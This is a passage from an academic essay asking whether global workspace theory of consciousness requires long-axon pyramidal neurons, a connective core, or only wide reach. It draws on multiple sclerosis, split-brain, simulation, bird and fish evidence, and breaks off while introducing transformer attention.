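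Mashour and colleagues cite a related result in which late activity in visual areas indicated whether a person had detected a sound. This fits the idea that a broadcast also reaches processors with no obvious use for it. However, a visual area could register that something happened without receiving any detail about the sound.

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a larger test of predictions that supporters of the workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, had agreed on in advance. In the experiment, 256 people viewed faces, objects and letters. The workspace theory predicted a brief period of synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the visual areas that respond to each category. The planned measure of phase synchrony did not show this. An exploratory measure, based on whether signal strength in two places rises and falls together, did show connectivity that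 depended on what the person was viewing. Dehaene replied that the theory had predicted this brief increase in long-distance connectivity. His reading is reasonable, but an exploratory result is weaker evidence than a planned one. The pictures were also always clearly visible, so the experiment did not compare seen with unseen stimuli.

All of this evidence fits the cell, network and reach readings equally well. Gaillard and colleagues attribute the widespread responses to axons from layers II/III, but they could not determine from their electrode recordings which layer a signal came from. The recordings also don't show whether the signals passed through a core.

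### White-matter damage in multiple sclerosis

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the myelin around axons. Early in the disease, the damage is greatest in the white matter, where the long axons run. If conscious access depends on those axons, patients should have more trouble becoming conscious of a brief stimulus, while unconscious processing that relies on shorter connections should be less affected.

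Reuter, Del Cul and colleagues (2007), in *Intact subliminal processing and delayed conscious access in multiple sclerosis*, tested this with a digit that appeared for 16 milliseconds. After a delay of up to 150 milliseconds, a ring of letters and another digit appeared around its position and acted as a mask. Participants judged whether the first digit was larger than 5, then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "seen". The longer the delay, the easier the digit was to see. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy,

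accuracy = a + b / (1 + e^(−c(t − T))),

where t is the delay, a is the lowest accuracy, b is the total rise and c is the steepness. T is the threshold, the delay at which accuracy has risen halfway. They fitted a second curve to the ratings in the same way.

In 2009, Reuter, Del Cul and colleagues repeated the test with patients who had just had their first symptoms of multiple sclerosis (*White matter damage impairs access to consciousness in multiple sclerosis*).

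| Study | Participants | Threshold from accuracy | Threshold from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 22 patients, 22 controls | 77 ms against 63 ms | 76 ms against 67 ms |
| 2009 | 18 patients, 18 controls | 69 ms against 57 ms | 73 ms against 59 ms |

The patients needed a delay about 10 to 15 milliseconds longer than the comparison group did to see the digit. The 2007 figures probably understate the difference, because they leave out five patients who could not see the digit even at the longest delay. In both groups, most visibility ratings were close to one end of the scale or the other. Lengthening the delay mainly let people see the digit on more trials, and did little to make a half-seen digit clearer.

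A second task measured unconscious processing. Participants responded to the digit in the mask and ignored the digit before it. People respond faster when the two digits match, even when the delay is too short for them to see the first one. The patients also showed this effect, known as priming, so signals from the unseen digit reached the systems that process numbers. This makes damage to the eyes or optic nerves an unlikely explanation for the higher thresholds. The researchers had also excluded anyone with a history of optic neuritis, an inflammation of the optic nerve that is common in the disease.

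The contrast between impaired conscious and intact unconscious processing may be less sharp than this suggests. In the 2007 study, the patients took about 100 milliseconds longer than the controls to respond even on trials with an unseen digit. Both experiments were also too small to rule out a modest reduction in priming. *Delayed access to conscious processing in multiple sclerosis* describes a later brain-imaging study of 30 patients and 34 controls. Conscious access was again slower in the patients, but their brains were also less active than the controls' during unconscious processing.

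In 2009, Reuter and colleagues also looked for where the damage was, using an MRI measure that falls when tissue loses myelin. Patients with higher thresholds had more damage in the white matter of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (a correlation of −0.77 between threshold and the MRI measure) and in a tract that connects the back of the brain to the frontal lobe (−0.69). Both results fit the workspace theory. The third significant correlation, −0.67, was in the left cerebellum, which the theory did not predict. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's links with the prefrontal cortex might explain it. They had first searched the white matter for correlations, then retested the places they found in the same 18 patients, which tends to exaggerate correlations.

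These studies support the view that conscious access depends on fast, reliable routes between distant processors. They also slightly favour the network reading, since two of the three correlations involve connections of the prefrontal cortex. They don't favour one type of cell over another, because the disease strips myelin from axons whatever layer they come from.

An axon that has lost myelin may still conduct, only more slowly or less reliably. A wiring diagram of the patient's brain could then look unchanged, with every processor still within reach, yet the patient would miss stimuli that other people see. The reach reading is therefore incomplete unless reach includes whether a signal arrives soon enough and strongly enough to have an effect.

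Damage to long-range connections mostly affects the content of consciousness and leaves the person awake. *Different diseases, same circuits*, a 2025 review, notes that multiple sclerosis rarely causes coma. It describes two exceptional patients whose first symptom was coma and who both recovered fully. Nobody had measured whether their white matter was more severely damaged than other patients'.

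### Split brains and the question of two streams

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, an operation called callosotomy. This removes most of the direct connections between the hemispheres but leaves those within each hemisphere intact. Each hemisphere receives touch from the opposite hand and sight from the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In a well-known demonstration, a patient sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and neither hemisphere combines the words into "hotdog".

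Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. When touched on a finger, all three could usually indicate the place with the same hand (7 of 8 trials, 26 of 26 and 3 of 4), but they mostly failed to indicate the matching place on the other hand (3 of 8, 4 of 30 and 0 of 3).

One of them, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand, so they stopped after one trial. Yet she could locate touches on that hand without difficulty. Using that hand, she also copied all nine gestures the researchers showed her, but she made only 4 of 12 correctly when they asked for them in words. She built five of six block patterns with her left hand but could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right, which she blamed on her eyesight.

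Researchers disagree about whether such a patient has two streams of conscious access. On the two-stream view, each hemisphere has its own workspace, and TJ's right hemisphere was conscious of the object that her left hemisphere denied feeling. On the other view, her right hemisphere processed the object unconsciously. Blindsight shows that accurate responses alone don't settle this. The test is whether many processors can use the content. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, quotes the neuroscientist Michael Miller on a patient who can't name a comb held in the left hand but, when asked to use it, runs it through their hair. Recognising an object and using it properly involves more than a forced guess, so the two-stream view is plausible, but a few such actions don't prove that many processors can use the content.

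Yair Pinto and colleagues, however, concluded that completely cutting the corpus callosum divides perception but leaves consciousness undivided. Their patients could respond with either hand, and in speech, to things in both halves of the visual field, though they could not compare things across the two halves. Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga replied that one hemisphere may have picked up cues from the other's behaviour, such as a slight movement. Bekir and colleagues, who include Volz and Gazzaniga, found no sign of such unity in their own patients.

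The results are convincing for touch but mixed elsewhere. A patient known as NR, who also had a complete cut, built every block pattern with both hands and followed five of six spoken commands with his left. He named three of five objects in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues counted this as chance performance (p = 0.058), but one more correct answer would have counted as success. NR may have language and spatial abilities in both hemispheres, or his regular practice with similar puzzles may have helped.

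Both sides of the dispute accept that some information no longer crosses after a complete cut. This counts against the idea that having the right cells is enough, because both hemispheres keep huge numbers of long-axon pyramidal neurons, and probably most of their internal hubs, but lose a good route between processors on opposite sides. If Pinto and colleagues are right that one stream of access remains, the remaining route might run through structures beneath the cortex, which would weaken the case for long cortical axons.

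### How few callosal fibres are enough

A fourth patient, BT, was supposed to have his corpus callosum cut completely, but the surgeon stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. About a centimetre of fibres remained at the back, in the splenium, which mostly connects visual areas. Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others, but he passed all of them. He indicated the matching place on his other hand in 10 of 10 trials and named four of five objects in his left hand.

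*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports resting brain scans of BT and other patients. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the study compared four patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut and two whose corpus callosum was partly cut with 100 healthy adults. BT had about 10% of the corpus callosum left, and the other patient with a partial cut had about 62%. In the four patients with a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less synchronised than normal. In both patients with a partial cut, activity looked nearly normal across the whole brain.

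Ten per cent of the corpus callosum contains about 25 million axons, if the axons are evenly packed. Rosen and Halgren's map has 180 × 180 = 32,400 pairs of areas on opposite sides of the brain, so about 770 fibres would remain per pair, compared with about 7,700 in an intact brain. These averages measure only total capacity, because the fibres do not connect all the pairs directly. Signals from touch and frontal areas would have to travel to the back of the brain, across the splenium and forward again.

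The bedside tests don't require much capacity either. Reporting how many fingers someone is holding up, with five possible answers, takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. BT's results show that simple content of several kinds can cross a narrow bridge, but not that he can transfer the full detail of a scene or a texture as well as anyone else.

Santander and colleagues found signs of unusual routes from the front of the brain to the back, and suggest that BT's brain reorganised itself in the six years after surgery. Earlier patients with only the splenium intact failed some tests given within months of the operation. That fits a gradual recovery, but those patients may also have had fewer fibres left. Researchers first tested BT 70 months after surgery, so nobody knows whether he ever had the symptoms.

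*On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* compares scans of 22 patients before and after callosotomy. Synchrony between the hemispheres fell most in the frontal and parietal association areas, where the workspace theory locates many workspace neurons, and less in areas for basic vision, touch and movement. The few patients scanned over several years showed no recovery. Comparing partial with complete cuts again suggested that signals can travel between remote regions through several synapses.

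BT's case supports the reach reading better than the other two, because direct connections between the left and right prefrontal cortex were apparently unnecessary as long as another route existed. The case is still compatible with the network reading, since each hemisphere kept its own internal connections and the remaining fibres may join parts of a core. It is also compatible with the cell reading, because the bridge consists of long cortical axons. Synchrony in a scan is weaker evidence than the behaviour, since a shared input could produce it.

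Miller thinks a unified consciousness may need a critical section at the back of the corpus callosum, but a single patient can't establish this. Fernandez reports that his team also wants to know whether a similar bundle at the front would work just as well, and whether there is a minimum number of fibres.

### Weaker connections in simulated brains

In a simulation, researchers can weaken connections directly instead of relying on disease or surgery. Mashour and colleagues describe a 2018 model of the macaque cortex by Joglekar and colleagues, which uses connection strengths that Markov and colleagues measured with tracers. In the model, an input to the primary visual cortex travels up through the visual areas. If it is strong enough when it reaches the prefrontal cortex, it triggers ignition in a network that includes the posterior parietal cortex.

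Weakening the connections can have a large effect because the losses multiply along a route. Suppose a signal has to cross five connections and each passes on 80% of it. The last area receives 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original signal. If every connection becomes half as strong, the last area receives 0.4⁵, or about 1%, which is 32 times less. Moderate weakening along a whole route can therefore push a signal below the threshold for ignition, even though every connection still exists.

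Stronger connections do not automatically help, because local inhibition in the model has to balance the excitation from other areas to keep activity stable. Klatzmann and colleagues later used a similar model, also based on macaque wiring, to simulate the detection of a faint stimulus. As in the workspace simulations, feedback is slower than the forward signals and helps sustain ignition. Weakening only the feedback in such a model should leave the first wave of activity largely intact but make ignition shorter or less likely. That would resemble what Gaillard and colleagues recorded with masked words.

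These models support the idea that routes must be strong enough in both directions, but they give little support to the idea that cells in layers II/III are needed. According to Mashour and colleagues, adding layers to this kind of model produced different rhythms for signals going up and down the hierarchy, but ignition had already appeared in models without layers.

The models are also based on a cortex with a core, so weakening its connections does not show whether the core itself matters. To test that, a modeller would have to rearrange the connections while keeping their number, strength and length the same. Shuffling them at random within those limits might not be enough, because Markov and colleagues found that random networks with the macaque's distance rule contain about as many cliques as the real cortex. The modeller would have to break up the core deliberately, then check whether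 a signal from any area could still ignite the network and reach all the others.

### Separating the cells, the pattern and the reach

Cutting an axon stops the cell's output to its target, changes the network's pattern of connections and may put some processors out of reach. A callosotomy does all three at once, so a patient's symptoms cannot show which effect mattered. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to change one while holding the other two as steady as possible.

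Monkeys could learn to detect a faint picture and report what it was. A cue after the picture would tell them whether to answer with an eye movement, press a lever or wait and choose a matching picture. Because they could not know in advance which response they would need, success on all three would indicate that the content was available to several processors. Researchers would then compare three interventions:

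1. They would use light to silence the long-axon cells of layers II/III that run between two areas, and leave enough deep-layer cells active to carry the signal. In other sessions they would silence the deep-layer cells instead, and match the total loss of signal.
2. They would silence connections inside the core, but only where other routes of similar strength still link all the processors. For comparison, they would silence an equal amount of connection outside the core.
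3. They would block a long connection completely and replace it with an electronic link that reads the activity in one area and stimulates the other. As a control, the link would deliver the same amount of stimulation in a scrambled pattern.

| Intervention | Cell reading | Network reading | Reach reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the layer II/III cells, keep the route | Access fails, if the cells must be in these layers | Access survives | Access survives |
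| Silence the core, keep other routes | Access survives | Access fails | Access survives |
| Replace the axons with an electronic link | Access fails | Access returns | Access returns |

The third intervention would be the hardest to carry out, because existing electrodes can read from and stimulate only a small fraction of the neurons in an area. If it failed, the reason might only be that the link was too crude. Success would show that the content can cross that gap without an axon. But the rest of the monkey's brain would still be full of long-axon pyramidal neurons, and a defender of the cell reading could say that conscious access still depended on them. To answer that, the researchers would have to replace one connection after another.

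## Whether the theory requires these cells, this network pattern or only wide reach

No experiment has yet separated the effects of the cells, the network pattern and the wide reach. For now, the choice between them depends on whether workspace theorists' explanation of conscious access requires long axons or hubs.

### Three conditions on the wiring

On all three readings, a workspace selects one content and broadcasts it to many processors. The readings differ in what they require of the connections:

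- Cell reading: the connections that carry the content between distant areas are axons of pyramidal neurons, which also receive signals back from distant areas. A strict version adds that these neurons lie in layers II/III.
- Network reading: a small set of nodes has dense connections among its own members, and most routes between other parts of the network pass through it. The nodes and connections can consist of anything.
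- Reach reading: each processor whose content might be selected has a route to every other processor, and the content arrives soon enough and strongly enough to make a difference there.

Any workspace has to meet the reach condition, because it cannot broadcast a content to a processor that the content cannot affect. The cell and network readings each add a further requirement, and a system could meet either one without the other. Long-axon pyramidal neurons could form a network without hubs, like the 12-node clock face, and an engineer could build a connective core out of computer chips.

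The network condition is hard to apply because nobody has settled how small, dense or central a core must be. The macaque core that Markov and colleagues found is dense, with 92% of its possible connections, but not small, since it contains 17 of the 29 areas they studied.

### What workspace theorists have written

The best textual evidence that the theory requires specific cells is the 1998 paper in which Dehaene and colleagues define the workspace as a set of cortical neurons with long excitatory axons. Taken literally, this definition excludes any system without such neurons. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) wrote that access occurs when information becomes available to many brain systems "through a network of neurons with long-range axons". This wording is less decisive evidence for the requirement, because the neurons could be part of what access is or only the means by which brains achieve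 it.

The 1998 paper also supports the network reading. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the workspace is so thoroughly interconnected that only one representation can be active in it at a time, while the local connections within processors allow several at once. If so, people are conscious of one thing at a time because of how the connections are arranged, whatever type of cell forms them.

Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, separates the network pattern from its material much more explicitly. He translates the workspace into a "biology-free" description of connections and activity, then looks for a match in real brains. He counts anything that lets one process directly influence another as a connection, whatever the mechanism. He wants the theory to cover humans, crows and octopuses, and in principle extraterrestrials and robots. He recommends looking for the same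 profile in any species: modules nested inside larger modules, short paths and a pronounced connective core. However, he proposes this profile as a plausible basis for the workspace, not as a requirement for every workspace.

The reading that the theory requires only wide reach draws on passages in which global availability itself is what matters. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache postulate that this availability is what people experience as a conscious state, and Dehaene (2026) repeats the statement almost word for word.

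In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) give the fullest account of what availability involves. They distinguish it from self-monitoring, such as knowing how confident one is, which they count as a separate kind of consciousness. Their example of availability is a thirsty elephant that walks straight to a water hole up to 50 kilometres away. The elephant has to combine what it perceives and remembers, choose one destination, stick to that choice over time and coordinate its whole body to get there.

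Dehaene, Lau and Kouider describe a car whose low-fuel light comes on. The signal doesn't affect the rest of the car, which drives past petrol stations even if they are on its navigation map. To give the car global availability, an engineer would have to let its modules share the information and work together on the problem. This remedy involves no neurons or hubs. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider call their position "resolutely computational", and they say that a network of cortical neurons implements the human bottleneck.

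Their car example also shows that connections alone are not enough. In many modern cars, the electronic units share a data bus, a common line on which every unit can pick up every message. The fuel signal can reach the navigation system, but the car will still drive past the petrol station unless the navigation system has a program that uses the signal.

### What consciousness is and how brains produce it

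In global workspace theory, conscious access is global availability. The further claim that long-axon pyramidal neurons make information globally available describes how human brains achieve it. That claim can be true of every human being without being a requirement for every conscious system, just as the body uses muscle to circulate blood but an artificial heart can circulate it without muscle.

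Workspace theorists often make the functional and anatomical claims together. On a single slide, Dehaene equates the experience of consciousness with global availability and links conscious access to the ignition of neurons in prefrontal and other association areas. In this account, the set of active neurons determines what the person is conscious of.

The theorists' response to new anatomy is a better guide than their wording to whether the theory requires particular cells. In 2020, Mashour and colleagues gave the deep layers a larger role but kept the rest of the theory. If the theory defined consciousness as the activity of layer II/III neurons, that change would have required a new definition. They treated it as an anatomical detail, which suggests that the claim about layers was always a claim about how human brains work.

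### The argument for the reach reading

The case for the reach reading is an argument with three premises:

1. Workspace theory explains conscious access by what broadcast does. A content is conscious because many processors can use it.
2. Wiring made of another material, or arranged in another pattern, could deliver the same contents to the same processors at the same times.
3. If a theory explains something by what a mechanism does, it requires only that some mechanism does it.
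4. Therefore, long-axon neurons and connective cores are each one way to implement a workspace, and the theory requires neither.

The premise about broadcast is largely correct. A person who sees a word can repeat it, remember it and act on it because the systems for speech, memory and action all have access to the word, and this explanation doesn't refer to any cell type. But workspace theorists also want to explain why only one content is selected, why ignition is sudden and why activity then persists. To select a content and hold it, a workspace needs competition and feedback as well as delivery. The argument therefore shows at most that wide reach is all the theory requires of the wiring, which is only part of what a workspace needs.

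Partial evidence suggests that other wiring could do the same. The 1998 simulation had no layers, and later models of the macaque cortex ignited without them. In the split-brain patient BT, simple content crossed between the hemispheres on about a tenth of the usual fibres. But nobody has built a system with different wiring that matches a human workspace in both detail and timing. The premise is that other wiring could work, which is plausible because delivering a signal does not seem to depend on anything unique to pyramidal neurons.

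The most contentious step is from the claim that broadcast explains consciousness to the claim that consciousness requires it. The requirement is hard to deny for conscious access, because access is the availability of a content to many processors. Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, are sceptical about machine consciousness, but they accept that workspace theorists should regard an artificial system with a computationally equivalent workspace as conscious.

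The same step is much less secure for experience. *Conscious machines*, a reply to Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, objects that they ask the wrong question, because what matters is whether a machine has subjective experiences such as seeing colours or feeling emotions. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider had pointed out that people who lose availability and self-monitoring, as in blindsight, also lose the experience.

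This evidence links experience to availability in humans, but it cannot show that availability is enough for experience. Every person studied had pyramidal neurons and a cortex with hubs, so experience might depend on those as well. Extending the argument from access to experience also requires accepting Dehaene and Naccache's postulate that the two are the same.

### Whether consciousness could be tied to a material

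A defender of the cell reading can compare consciousness to water. People could recognise water by what it does, such as filling rivers and quenching thirst, long before chemists found that it is H₂O. Many philosophers now hold that a liquid with a different composition would not be water even if it did all the same things. On the defender's view, people likewise first identified consciousness by its role, and neuroscientists then found that certain neurons fill that role, so a machine that does the same job with other parts has only an imitation of consciousness. Block contrasts this physicalist position with functionalism.

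The position is coherent, but it needs a reason to identify consciousness with the cells rather than with their role. Chemists had such a reason to identify water with its composition, which explains its boiling point, its density and much else. Long axons mainly explain how a signal gets from one area to another, and anything else that delivered the signal would explain this equally well. The anatomy also does not show which type of cell to choose, because long axons come from layers III and VI, while dendritic integration theory emphasises cells in layer V.

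Conscious access is more like circulation, which is something a system does, than like water, which is defined by what it is made of. Whether experience is more like water is unresolved. Even if it is, the relevant material could be something all neurons share, in which case its connection with long axons would be incidental.

### Limited capacity and exclusivity

A defender of the network reading can argue that the reach reading leaves out the essential fact that only one content at a time gets into the workspace. Shanahan attributes this limit to competition for the core. If the theory is partly an explanation of the limit, a system without it might not be a workspace.

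A limit on capacity does not have to come from the pattern, however. Suppose that two contents receive inputs of 1 and 0.9, and that each inhibits the other with strength w. Their activities, a and b, are

a = max(0, 1 − wb) and b = max(0, 0.9 − wa).

If w is 0.5, the activities settle at about 0.73 and 0.53, so both contents stay active. If w is 2 and the stronger content gets ahead, its activity settles at 1 and the other's at 0. With a large enough head start, the weaker content can win instead, settling at 0.9 while the stronger one falls to 0. The wiring is the same in every case, and only the strength of the inhibition determines whether the contents coexist or one excludes the other. A core would not guarantee exclusivity, because hubs with weak inhibition could carry two contents at once.

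The network reading gets more support from the space and energy that wiring requires. For 100 contents to inhibit one another directly, a brain needs 100 × 99 = 9,900 connections. If they all send signals to one shared inhibitory unit that inhibits them all in return, 200 connections are enough, provided that each content also excites itself strongly enough for the winner to survive. The shared unit is a hub. Because wiring uses space and energy in any nervous system, an animal brain with a workspace is likely to have hubs. This is a good explanation of why brains have hubs, but it does not rule out a workspace without them in a system where connections need few resources.

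### Timing, dendrites and the thalamus

Consciousness disappears in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, although the connections of the cortex and thalamus are the same as in wakefulness. Aru and colleagues add that even the local responses of sensory areas can remain the same. They conclude that consciousness depends on processes that differ between conscious and unconscious brains, and a wiring diagram does not show these processes.

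They favour dendritic integration theory, which involves coupling between the two input zones of large layer V neurons. Various anaesthetics uncouple them. The neuron remains intact and can still fire, but feedback no longer influences what it does. The coupling depends on metabotropic receptors, which modellers usually leave out of artificial neural networks, and part of the thalamus may control these receptors. Timing matters because, if the same connection had a longer delay, the feedback could arrive too late to combine with the sensory signal.

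This is a strong objection to any claim that wiring is sufficient for consciousness, whether the wiring consists of certain cells, a core or routes to every processor. It is a weaker argument that the theory requires more than wide reach. If feedback arrives at a dendrite but has no effect on the neuron, the content has made no difference there, so the reach condition is not met. A defender of the reach reading can therefore say that anaesthesia removes effective reach while leaving the axons in place. If so, a wiring diagram alone cannot show whether a brain meets the condition.

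The evidence on anaesthesia gives even less support to the 1998 version of the cell reading, because the crucial cells are in a different layer and their dendrites are the part that matters. Other hardware could also reproduce the response to simultaneous inputs. It is easy to build a circuit that produces a large output only when two inputs arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, though a real neuron does much more.

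Aru and colleagues also reply that the relevant process may be impossible to separate from living cells. They compare it to cellular respiration, by which cells turn the energy in organic molecules into a form they can use. A computer can simulate respiration, but the simulation supplies no energy to any cell, because the process needs real molecules. They claim only that researchers should take seriously the possibility that consciousness works this way.

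The comparison with respiration is weak for conscious access. Respiration physically supplies energy, whereas broadcast changes what other processors can do, and a machine can actually produce that change. If a robot's camera detects a fire and every system in the robot responds, the information has become available to those systems. The comparison might hold for experience, but nobody has been able to test this.

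### Birds

Birds are a test case for the strict reading that the theory requires these particular cells, because most of their forebrain is organized in clusters of cells instead of layers. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) combines more than four decades of tracing studies into a map of the pigeon's telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals. The map has 52 regions and 344 one-way connections, 13% of the 2,652 possible.

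Five regions stand out as hubs. They have the highest betweenness and are the only ones in the top ten for both incoming and outgoing connections:

| Hub | Rough counterpart in mammals |
|---|---|
| Nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) | Prefrontal cortex |
| Arcopallium dorsale and arcopallium intermedium | Premotor areas |
| Area parahippocampalis | Part of the hippocampal system |
| Area corticoidea dorsolateralis | Cingulate cortex, judging by its connections |

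Shanahan and colleagues suggest that these five hubs form a connective core. Their list of connections includes 10 of the 20 possible one-way links among the hubs. This 50% density is about four times that of the whole map but far below the macaque core's 92%. The NCL and the two premotor hubs all have links to one another in both directions. The hippocampal hub has links with only one of these three, and the cingulate-like hub has links only with the hippocampal hub. By the formal test, only the NCL and the two premotor hubs belong to the rich club. Whether the pigeon meets the network condition therefore depends on how dense a core has to be.

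The map may also underestimate the number of connections, because a missing entry means only that no published study has reported that connection. According to *Connectomes*, a later review, the map is still the only one of its kind for any bird.

The pigeon's brain network has fairly wide reach, with an average path of 2.4 steps between regions. Requiring signals to reach every processor would be too strict, however, because in the map no region sends signals to the olfactory bulb, and the globus pallidus sends none to the other 51 regions. Routes outside the telencephalon might provide the missing connections, but it makes more sense to apply the reach condition only to processors that take part in the workspace. The 1998 proposal already excluded processors without connections in both directions.

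Long routes seem to matter when pigeons learn. *Enhanced Hippocampus–Nidopallium Caudolaterale Interaction in Visual–Spatial Associative Learning of Pigeons* reports that the interaction between the hippocampus and the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) differs between correct and incorrect trials. Several indirect routes link these regions, and some may run through the hubs, but nobody yet knows which route the signals take.

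Connections alone do not show that birds are conscious. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues recorded from neurons in the NCL of two carrion crows that had learned to report whether they had seen a faint visual stimulus. The cue showing the crows how to respond appeared only after the stimulus had gone, so they could not prepare the movement in advance. At first, the neurons' activity depended mostly on the stimulus's strength. Later it depended on what the crow would report, even when the stimuli were equally strong. In humans and monkeys, researchers treat this kind of late activity as a sign of conscious access.

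If it is also a sign of access in crows, the strict cell reading is wrong, because crows have no layers II/III like those of mammals. A looser version could count any neuron with a long axon, but would lose the link with cortical layers that gave the 1998 proposal its anatomical content. Birds and mammals do have some similarities at the level of cells. Shanahan and colleagues cite evidence that some bird neurons correspond to those of layers IV and V, and that part of the auditory forebrain has layers resembling those of the cortex.

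The network reading fits the evidence from birds better, since birds and mammals both have hubs even though they last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. The hippocampal hub probably comes from that ancestor, but the NCL and the premotor hubs may have evolved separately. If the same pattern evolved twice, it is probably useful, but its use may be reducing the amount of wiring rather than broadcasting specifically. The map and the recordings also come from different species. The bird evidence counts against the strict cell reading but does not settle whether a workspace needs a core, because the bird brains studied so far have both hubs and wide reach.

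### Fish and other vertebrates

In *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, Zacks and Jablonka (2023) extend the workspace to animals with no neocortex, the six-layered cortex of mammals. They list pyramidal neurons of layers II/III among the theory's assumptions, then look for the same functions in fish, which means giving up that assumption.

Zacks and Jablonka suggest that the counterpart of the hippocampus was the main hub of the workspace in early vertebrates. In fish, it receives information from all the senses, exchanges signals with the systems for value and movement, and has internal loops that can sustain activity. Most information from the upper part of the forebrain has to pass through it to affect behaviour, so it could be a bottleneck. It also stores memories of events, so it would be both a processor and the workspace. They think these functions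 separated later, in mammals and birds.

This partly fits the network reading, because a region that everything passes through is a hub. But a connective core is a set of hubs, and it is unclear whether fish have such a set.

Zacks and Jablonka argue that the loops between the thalamus and the cortex exist only in mammals, and that even in mammals smell signals reach the cortex without first passing through the thalamus. They conclude that a minimal form of consciousness does not need these loops, although more complex forms might.

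The fish evidence is weaker than the evidence from crows. Zacks and Jablonka start from the view that consciousness is much older than mammals, and they use a flexible kind of learning as its marker, which a critic could reject. They know of no attempt to detect ignition in fish. They propose cutting the connections between the midbrain, where most senses come together, and the hippocampal region in only one direction or the other, while leaving both regions connected to the systems for movement. They expect this to impair complex learning but not simple learning. Such a result would support their proposal, but it would not show whether the theory requires the network pattern or only wide reach, because the cut removes both a hub's connections and a route for signals.

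### Replacing the long axons

A thought experiment can separate conditions that always occur together in animals. Suppose surgeons gradually replace every long axon in a person's brain with a radio link. A sensor detects each spike where the axon began, and a receiver at each place where it ended affects the next neuron as the axon did. Cell bodies, dendrites and short axons stay as they were. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) note that laboratories routinely record and trigger spikes in single neurons and even small networks. By Rosen and Halgren's estimate, the surgeons would need about 2.4 billion links for the connections between cortical areas alone.

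Each radio link would have to copy the axon's delay. A spike that travels 100 millimetres at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds, while a radio signal covers the distance in less than a nanosecond. Without an added delay, feedback would arrive too early, and rhythms in distant areas would lose their timing. The surgeons would also have to keep the synapses alive, since axons supply them with proteins.

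After the operation, every neuron fires exactly as it would have before, and the person can still name a rose, remember it and reach for it. If the theory requires only wide reach or this network pattern, the workspace is unchanged, because the operation preserves both. Dendritic integration theory gives no obvious reason to think otherwise, since the same signals reach the same dendrites at the same time.

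Taken literally, the cell reading implies that the workspace no longer exists, because no neuron has a long axon any more. This is very hard to defend as a claim about conscious access, since the rose is still available to speech, memory and action. A defender could say that the person now has access without experience, but that abandons the cell reading as an account of access. A defender could also count a pyramidal neuron with a radio link as a workspace neuron, but the requirement is then the exchange of signals rather than the axon.

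Next, the surgeons remove the core's role by giving every pair of processors a direct link and disconnecting the old routes between them. If each of the 360 cortical areas in Rosen and Halgren's map counts as one processor, this takes 360 × 359 = 129,240 one-way links. Every processor is now one step from every other, and none is a hub. The former core areas still combine information, but signals between other areas no longer pass through them.

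If the surgeons do nothing else, each processor may receive 359 messages at once. Reach is as wide as possible, but no content has been selected, so nothing is broadcast. To restore the workspace, the surgeons have to add strong inhibition between the processors to select one content, and set each link's delay so that messages arrive when they did before.

| Change to the brain | Cell reading | Network reading | Reach reading |
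|---|---|---|---|
| Radio links replace the long axons | No workspace | Workspace | Workspace |
| Direct links join every pair, with no selection | No workspace | No workspace | The wiring is adequate, but nothing is broadcast |
| Direct links join every pair, and inhibition selects one content | No workspace | No workspace | Workspace |

If the surgeons used pyramidal axons instead of radio for the direct links, the last two brains would meet the cell condition but still have no core.

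The brain with direct links and selection is the hardest case for the network reading. A defender could argue that whatever selects the winning content must be a hub. That would be true if a single shared inhibitory unit made the selection, but not if every processor inhibited every other directly. A person with such a brain could still report, remember and act on one content at a time, so it is hard to say what kind of access they would have lost. The network reading is therefore more convincing as an account of how brains can have a workspace when wiring takes up space and energy than as a condition on every workspace.

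Reach is necessary for broadcast, because without a route to the speech system the person could not name the rose. It is not sufficient, because the brain with direct links and no selection has reach but no broadcast. Shanahan borrows a definition of information as "a difference that makes a difference", and on that definition the name of the rose is broadcast only if its arrival changes what many processors can then do.

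## What dense attention connects in a language model

The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, has connections similar in breadth to those of a hypothetical brain with direct links between all its processors. One step of its computation can carry information from any word in a text to any later word. It has no axons, so it does not satisfy the cell reading. Whether it satisfies the network or the reach reading depends on what its connections join.

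### The attention equation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, then a feed-forward block processes each position separately. For example, the larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 36 layers and 2,880 numbers in each vector.

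Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translation. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and have their own learned matrices. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it may read, then mixes their values according to how well the keys match:

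Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V.

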